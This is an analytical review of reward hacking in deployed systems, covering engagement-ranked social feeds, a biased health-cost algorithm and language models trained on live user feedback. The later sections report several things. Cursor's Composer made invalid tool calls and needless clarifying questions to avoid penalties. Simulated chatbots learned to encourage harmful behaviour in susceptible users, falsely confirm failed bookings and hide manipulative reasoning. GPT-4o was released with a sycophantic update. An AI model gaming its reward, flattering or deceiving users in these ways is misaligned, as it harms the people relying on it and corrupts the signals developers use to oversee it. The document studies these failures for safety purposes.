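The best direct comparison of engagement with what users say they want is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking relative to the chronological one.

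| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the chronological feed is the base policy and survey answers are the true reward, Twitter's choice of political tweets was reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, although its ranking as a whole was not, since users slightly preferred the tweets it chose. An average over all tweets would have hidden the problem with political tweets, just as average error hides high error on a small group.

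The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and because it compared posts at a single moment, it could not show whether the ranking changes people over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, after Twitter had become X, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on well-being or on hostility between parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to.

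These results show a gain in engagement without a detectable gain in well-being, but they do not establish that users were harmed. Whether the change in opinion counts as harm depends on what one thinks a feed is for, but users had not asked for that change.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the ranking objective. Their browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts among the top 30 to 50 items in people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. In a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. The other three brought in posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts likely to interest both parties,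 or news from reliable sources.

Averaged over the five rankings, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. An index of users' experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the news and stereotype rankings. Adding news was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news but did not detectably do so.

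The effects are small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. A platform-wide change might also alter what people post, which this design could not measure. The rise in time on X suggests that its ranking was not maximising use, so a less divisive feed need not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. The new rankings were also proxies, and the worse experiences suggest that they left out something users cared about.

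### What engagement says about people's values

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that behaviour is evidence too. Economists have usually trusted what people choose over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. *Bonsai* (2025) notes that a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Habit or provocation may explain some of the difference, but some of it is probably because the feed was less interesting without ranking. Milli and colleagues agree that engagement is a valuable signal and propose adding to it instead of discarding it.

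The newest evidence suggests the answer depends on the kind of engagement. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users how important they found each of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (a complete reversal) to 1 (a perfect match).

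Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched people's values less, with a correlation of −0.15. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values at between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the person's party. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), possibly because people often reply to posts they object to.

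Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies at that weight would supply about two-thirds of the total score. The weights may therefore explain much of the problem, and the company could change them while still using engagement data. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the records of individual engagement came from only 149 people and nobody has yet tested whether a lower weight on replies would bring the feed closer to users' values.

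Engagement over months may also be a better proxy than engagement today. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites an earlier industry paper, which found that signals of content quality are associated with lower predicted engagement but can keep more users in the long run. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap shrinks at a constant proportional rate, a two-week test would capture only about 29% of the final effect. A company that chooses rankings by short tests may therefore reject a change that would have benefited both its users and itself.

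### Health costs and health needs

Some proxies fail even when nobody is optimising against them. Health systems in the United States use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which predicted each patient's future health costs and treated high costs as a sign of need. At the same risk score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

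The cause was unequal access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors regularly and costs \$10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs \$6,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needier. More data would not fix this ranking, because the predictions are already correct. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for black and white patients.

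Laidlaw and colleagues cite this study, along with Lum and Isaac's work on policing in Oakland, as an example of real-world harm from reward hacking. The term fits the health software badly, because the program predicted a number and did not try different actions to see which raised its score. It found no loophole, and no correlation broke down as it learned, because the gap between cost and need was in the records from the start. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the more precise term "label bias" for a systematic difference between the outcome a model learns to predict and the outcome that matters.

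The distinction affects the remedy. Predicting a more direct measure of illness reduces the bias, whereas limiting how hard the software optimises would have achieved nothing. A better measure also helps with a feed, but the operator has to keep checking it, because the system will keep searching for ways to score well on the new measure.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy is reliable only for familiar behaviour, one remedy is to keep the system's behaviour familiar. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure of a policy, which is how often it reaches each combination of situation and action. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains $\Delta$ over that policy in standard deviations. Then

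$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}\right),$$

provided the new policy never does anything that the base policy never did. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the same measure of distance that robust training uses. If $r$ is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, while a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing. Training on the proxy minus a penalty for divergence makes the guaranteed gain as large as possible.

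In the feed example, provocation was always 1 in the past, so the guarantee covers only policies that keep it at 1. The best of these uses 9 units of quality and 1 of provocation, with a value of 8. The limit prevents the value from falling to −10, but it also excludes the best policy, which uses no provocation.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulators where they knew the true reward. The table shows the true reward for three of them. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

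| Training | Traffic | Pandemic controls | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

A limit on actions compares only what the two policies do in a given situation. It failed in blood glucose control, where the proxy rewarded spending less on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. A limit on the situations reached detects this drift.

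The pandemic results show the drawback of caution, since the limited policy did only slightly better than the base policy and stayed far from the best achievable. The results also somewhat overstate how well every limit works, because the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. An operator who could measure the true reward that well would need a proxy less. If the trusted policy already treats some people badly, staying close to it preserves that treatment.

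### Several rewards, and asking users

Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, such as by taking their average or minimum, because a system may find it harder to exploit all of them at once. This works only if the measures fail in different ways. Suppose the feed also counts shares, equal to $q + 3p$, and maximises the smaller of shares and engagement. Both rise as effort moves to provocation, so the system still puts all its effort there. If the second measure is instead a survey score of $q - \tfrac{1}{2}p$, it never exceeds engagement, so the system maximises the survey score by putting all its effort into quality. The survey score has to fall when provocation replaces quality, but it doesn't have to measure value exactly. Many platforms combine several kinds of engagement, and provocative posts can raise most of them together.

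Capping the reward is simpler but weaker. If engagement above 12 adds no reward, the feed gains nothing by going beyond 2 units of provocation, where the value is 6. But it also gains nothing by stopping there, because every amount from 2 to 10 earns the same reward. Amodei and colleagues also note that a cap would not stop the cleaning robot from shutting its eyes. For feedback loops like the one in the ad system, they suggest training the reward function in advance and then freezing it, so that the system's own decisions cannot distort it. The operator then cannot improve it with later data.

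Surveys provide information that engagement data lacks. Platforms ask users, for example, whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict the answers for unrated posts. Milli and colleagues report that a workshop of 18 experts on seven platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can help retain users. But survey answers are scarce compared with clicks, so engagement still dominates most rankings. The predicted answer is also a learned reward, so a ranking system that optimises it strongly may promote posts that the model overrates.

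Even when people accurately report what they want to see, ranking by their answers can produce a feed that some people would not want. When Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's roughly 20 tweets by what that person had asked to see, the feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. With so few tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil posts by opponents to promote. Favouring the less hostile of equally wanted tweets largely avoided the problem.

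*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young American adults to design news feeds for imagined people with stated values, which made them explain their trade-offs. This may produce more considered answers than a question below a post, but it takes far more effort, and the preferences participants express for an imaginary person may not be their own. All of these methods also consult only users. The targets of a hostile post may never see the feed that promotes it, so surveys of the feed's readers will not measure the harm to those targets.

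## Language models trained on live user feedback

Some developers train their chatbots on the thumbs-up ratings that users give to replies. These ratings are a cheap and plentiful measure of what users like, but training on them also means that the model can raise its reward by influencing the users who give them.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

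$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25 ,$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

The training method is called a policy gradient. A model gives each possible output some probability, and training makes outputs with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $a$ in situation $s$, and $R(s,a)$ for the reward. The direction in which to change the weights is

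$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The average on the right is over the current model's outputs. After an update, the stored user reactions are to an older model's outputs, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect suitable data for the next step. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

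The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 in the same period, and users would accept about 25 and reject about 54, down from 75. Programmers would get as much help as before with fewer interruptions.

Few chatbot users press a rating button, and a complaint such as "that's not what I asked for" has to be turned into a number or a corrected answer before a model can train on it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to train on such follow-up messages. Its experiments used a fixed set of past conversations, and it proposes training on live conversations as a next step.

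The more established method relies on paid raters, who compare answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. For mathematics and code, an automatic test can supply the reward instead. Wang and colleagues note that a reward model may learn to favour an authoritative tone because raters tended to approve of it, and that a test that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

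User feedback comes from the people the model is meant to help, but only from those who choose to respond, and they follow no common guidelines. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a user's messages can also reveal what that particular person wants to hear. They contrast this with paid rating, where the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters tend to share.

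### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers mainly train such agents in simulated coding environments. The person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer, so training on real use removes a source of error.

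In each cycle, software in the editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards. A training program then calculates how to change the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and its users supply the data for the next cycle.

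The process takes about five hours, so users can get several versions a day. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the current model or one very close to it, partly because older data would make it easier to reinforce a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. But the short cycle also means that a change none of the tests measures can reach users within hours.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the starting rates. If users kept 70% of edits before and the change is relative, they would now keep about 71.6%. Small gains can add up over frequent releases. However, kept edits and complaints are probably close to what the reward measures, so improvements in them are better evidence that training raised the reward than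 that people wrote better software. For example, users may keep an edit because they haven't noticed a bug in it.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Cursor's Composer model calls tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples gave it no negative reward.

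A model can learn from examples that its developer discards. Suppose that on a certain hard task a model makes a genuine attempt 99% of the time and a broken call 1% of the time, and the developer discards the broken calls. Most genuine attempts fail and earn −1, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely, even though none of them earned a reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

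Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1, an edit that the user rejects earns −1, and a question earns 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of success, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking earns more. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

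Tab also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion loses little. Composer's users have asked for work, so not penalising it for doing nothing is a flaw.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. Their examples give this argument limited support. Monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, and users' annoyance at broken tool calls could not affect the reward while Cursor was discarding those cases.

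### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Flattery is a harder test of the argument because users may enjoy it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model told people what they wanted to hear, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

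According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company trains its models on a weighted set of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

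Adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a model favour flattery even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the honest answer scores $1 - 0.5w$ and the flattering one scores 0.8. The flattering answer therefore scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.4. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it used.

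OpenAI's pre-release test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, and OpenAI released it because of that result. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in the test were also more likely to come back each day. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured approval and use, and a flattering model can increase both.

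The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as the update came out. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and started the full rollback the next day. Users exposed this hack through public complaints, after the thumbs ratings and the A/B test had favoured it.

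OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, plan an opt-in trial phase for some releases, and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. It did not commit to removing thumbs ratings from training.

The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. The company kept it because going back to an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases cannot show how much any one update contributed.

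GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating than the flattering model it replaced, which user complaints had helped to remove. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and these complaints became a reason to make it warmer. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

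### Simulated users and a susceptible 2%

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams and colleagues studied that effect in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

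Harmful behaviour emerged in all four experimental settings within a few rounds of training. The model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it, and to agree with extreme political views. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. In the booking setting, the ticket-buying software failed in a way that users could not see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

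At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for a setting that resembles therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of them "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else properly. It identified them from background details, such as signs that they were easily convinced, and the effect persisted when the details did not describe them as gullible.

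A simple calculation shows why the reward favours targeting. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 20% approve of harmful encouragement, while 20% of gameable users approve of sound advice and 90% approve of encouragement. If 2% of users are gameable, the average approval is:

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
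| Encourages only gameable users | 80.2% |

Targeting scores highest, but only by 1.4 points, so an operator who tracked average approval would see a slight improvement while one user in 50 received dangerous advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. With 2% gameable users, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

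Williams and colleagues also gave a trained model a private scratchpad for reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, but its reasoning quite often showed that it was willing to manipulate or deceive people for their supposed benefit. Its replies did not reveal this. A developer who read the scratchpad could therefore catch some of the manipulation, although the researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

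These experiments show what a model can learn from such a reward, but they don't measure how often real users would provide it. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they admit that their setting for advice about risky choices is unrealistic. They got similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

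### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Meta has since run similar training with real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, which people add to about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots whose training differed only in the weight given to hearts, with at least a million prompts for each.

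| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbots trained on hearts therefore tended to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Per million messages, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280, while messages containing "bye" rose from 7,200 to 28,000.

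Anyone who judged the live test by hearts alone would have chosen this version. The researchers found the problem by reading responses. The learned reward was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues say their method increased hearts while maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. However, that score is also a proxy, because it came from a reward model trained on paid raters' choices.

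The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The study broke down its results by type of conversation, not user, so it does not show whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently. It also tested finished models, whereas Williams and colleagues kept collecting new ratings and retraining.

User ratings of Anthropic's Claude provide evidence of what users reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, using a language model to flag conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some flagged conversations, the chatbot confirmed a user's stories of persecution, and in others it wrote every message the user sent to a romantic partner.

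The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when a user appeared to have already adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral verdicts in ways that did not reflect their own values. In those conversations, people often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". People who had been misled without noticing still gave high ratings, unlike those who had recognised the harm.

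The figures are correlations, and the ratings come only from people who chose to give them. They also apply to whole conversations, so they cannot show whether the same users would have liked a more careful answer less. In a separate sample drawn from all Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs.

Training on ratings would not necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to test prompts. The rate of the risky behaviour changed little, so the reward model neither reproduced the preference seen in the ratings nor corrected for it.

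### Which hacks users expose

Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the reward does capture what users want. Users can expose a reward hack only if they notice it and dislike it, and the system records their reaction.

Coding often meets these conditions. When a program crashes, the annoyed user usually complains or removes the code. By contrast, a false booking confirmation gets a good rating at first, and the user may not discover that it is false until they reach the airport. Users may never complain about flattery. User feedback generally discourages hacks that annoy people, but it can reinforce hacks that please them.

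*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, makes a claim similar to Cursor's. It argues that direct user feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking because it reflects real preferences. In a live test, training on direct feedback increased watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a learned reward model. This difference is not evidence of less reward hacking, because a feed that exploited its users' attention would also increase watch time.

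Public complaints are consistent with the distinction between annoying and pleasing hacks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents. It labels 43.4% as overeagerness and 9.1% as sycophancy. But the published reports come from the software site GitHub and two online forums, Hacker News and LessWrong, so the difference may reflect how programmers use agents more than which faults users notice.

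Some people recognise flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some of them stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. Conversations where flattery matters most then no longer include ratings from these people, and the remaining ratings come increasingly from people who like flattery, much as a group that leaves a service disappears from its training data.

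Waiting longer for feedback would expose more hacks, such as a booking that does not exist or a bug that appears a week later. But policy-gradient training works best on reactions to the current model, and with a five-hour cycle, feedback that arrives after a week is about a model roughly 30 versions old. Cursor currently gets feedback within an hour of most edits. It expects future agents to work on longer tasks, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer because users would judge a finished result. A developer can also keep the short cycle and use slower measures only to check the model, if it is willing to reverse changes that users liked at first.

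User ratings are not the only source of these faults. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every stage of several fully open training processes and found that it arose mainly before any training on preferences, when the models learned from general text and example answers. Earlier evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in models trained only on text, but a later test of OpenAI's models did not reproduce it. Ratings can also amplify a tendency they did not create, and OpenAI thinks this probably happened with GPT-4o.

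A model can also learn to cheat before release, by passing a developer's checks without doing the work. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan reported in December 2026 that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. To measure the effect of live feedback, a developer has to compare models that differ only in their use of it, as Han and colleagues did with heart reactions.

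## How well the reinforcement learning terms fit deployed systems

"Reward hacking" describes exactly what happened when Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions, because Cursor had wanted edits. The term fits less well when a feed provokes its readers and the company running it is content with the result. "Distributional shift" and "exploration" also mean somewhat different things outside the laboratory.

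| Term | Formal meaning | In a deployed system | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | The training distribution $p_0$ differs from the distribution in use, $p^*$ | A news model trained on Monday's clicks ranks Wednesday's stories | Errors rise, and the model may stay confident | The formal version takes $p^*$ as given, but a deployed system can help to create it |
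| Exploration | The learner takes an action that looks worse now in order to learn about it | A portal shows some readers a random story | Someone gets a worse result so that later choices improve | The formal learner bears its own losses, while users bear a company's, often in trials nobody planned as exploration |
| Reward hacking | A policy scores highly on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose | A chatbot says goodbye at every turn and collects more hearts | Strong optimisation separates the score from what it stood for | The operator may have wanted the score itself |
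| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and gives no weight to anything else | A navigation app fills a residential street with cars | People outside the objective do not count | The robot's owner wants the vase intact, but an operator may gain from ignoring the street |

Uneven errors have no row because the formal vocabulary has no separate term for them.

### Users as a state and users as data

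Suppose a feed shows a reader 100 top stories a month. At first the reader clicks 4% of crime stories and 5% of general news stories. After a month of nothing but crime stories, the reader has acquired a taste for them and clicks 10% of them.

An engineer who treats this as prediction from fixed data trains a model on the first month, predicts 4% for the second, and finds 10%. That is distributional shift, and engineers usually respond by retraining the model. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, the reader has moved from one state to another while the transition probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ stay the same. They would change only if something outside the model intervened, such as a rival app that made readers less patient.

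The choice of model affects what the system learns to do. A bandit algorithm shows general news because its click rate is 5%, compared with 4% for crime stories. A system that plans over a year compares 60 clicks from general news with 114 from crime stories (4 in the first month and 10 in each of the other eleven), so it shows crime stories and changes the reader. The Markov decision process describes the situation more accurately, but it also gives the system an incentive to change the reader. Krueger and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning typically encourages a learner to change its own inputs if this raises its reward. Supervised learning assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution, which excludes such changes in theory, but they can still happen in practice.

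We can't tell from either description whether the change is harmful. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, so the system has shifted its own data in a desirable way. They also distinguish a change in who uses a service from a change in what each user likes. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates without changing anyone's opinions. Total clicks could look the same if readers' opinions had changed instead.

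Performative prediction allows a model to change the population, but its basic form has no memory. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, no matter when it is deployed. The crime reader does not fit this assumption, since they would have different habits when shown general news in the first month and in the thirteenth. Researchers have proposed many extensions, but an operator that uses the basic form should not expect withdrawing a model to undo its effects.

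### Exploration that nobody planned

MSN explored deliberately, with a probability its engineers had set. Companies also learn from A/B tests, from new versions released to everyone, and from watching customers use a product. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) count watching customers as exploration. Their examples are Tesla, which trains new driving models on data from cars it has sold, and Uber, which hired test drivers to collect data on public roads. A Tesla running Autopilot crashed fatally near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

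Uber's and Tesla's products were both in effect undergoing public tests, as Raji and Dobbe say, but neither car was trying an uncertain manoeuvre to see what would happen, so a rule for choosing safer trials would not have applied. Safety researchers also study human supervision and the ability to interrupt a system. These safeguards existed in the two cases but did not work, and the US National Transportation Safety Board put much of the blame on how people used them. Uber's managers could review test drivers' behaviour after a trip but rarely did, which the board attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". Tesla's driver could take control at any time, but the car's check for hands on the wheel did not keep drivers attentive.

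Companies also tend to learn less from unplanned exploration, even though it can expose the public to risk. MSN's engineers knew the probability with which their system had shown each story, so they could reweight the results. But if a company replaces one version of a feed with another in December, it cannot easily separate the effect of the new version from the effect of Christmas. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which ordinary records can reveal how predictions affect people. It helps if the system randomised its predictions or produced distinct categories instead of a continuous score. With a continuous score and no randomness, the records are not guaranteed to reveal those effects.

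### Whose intention a hack defeats

Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns reward but defeats the designer's intent. If the company wanted advertising revenue, and that revenue rises with engagement, then the feed that put all ten units of effort into provocation served its designer's intent and was not reward hacking in this sense.

This objection does not affect the mathematics, because Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions, without reference to a designer. Under their definition, the feed has hacked its reward if the true reward is the value to readers, but not if it is the company's revenue. Anyone who claims that a system hacked its reward therefore needs to specify whose reward counts as the true one.

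Outsiders can rarely observe what an operator intended, but they can sometimes see how it responds once it learns of a problem. Cursor changed its reward. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update but accepted some sycophancy in the replacement to keep other improvements, which suggests that it did not want the flattery but was unwilling to sacrifice those improvements to eliminate it.

Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) argue in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that a company may escape responsibility by presenting deliberate conduct as a machine learning accident. They cite a class action which alleged that Facebook had overstated the time users spent watching videos, by as much as 900%, to increase its advertising revenue. The general point does not depend on whether the allegation is true, since a company has less reason to look for the cause of an error that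 raises its revenue.

### How one failure leads to another

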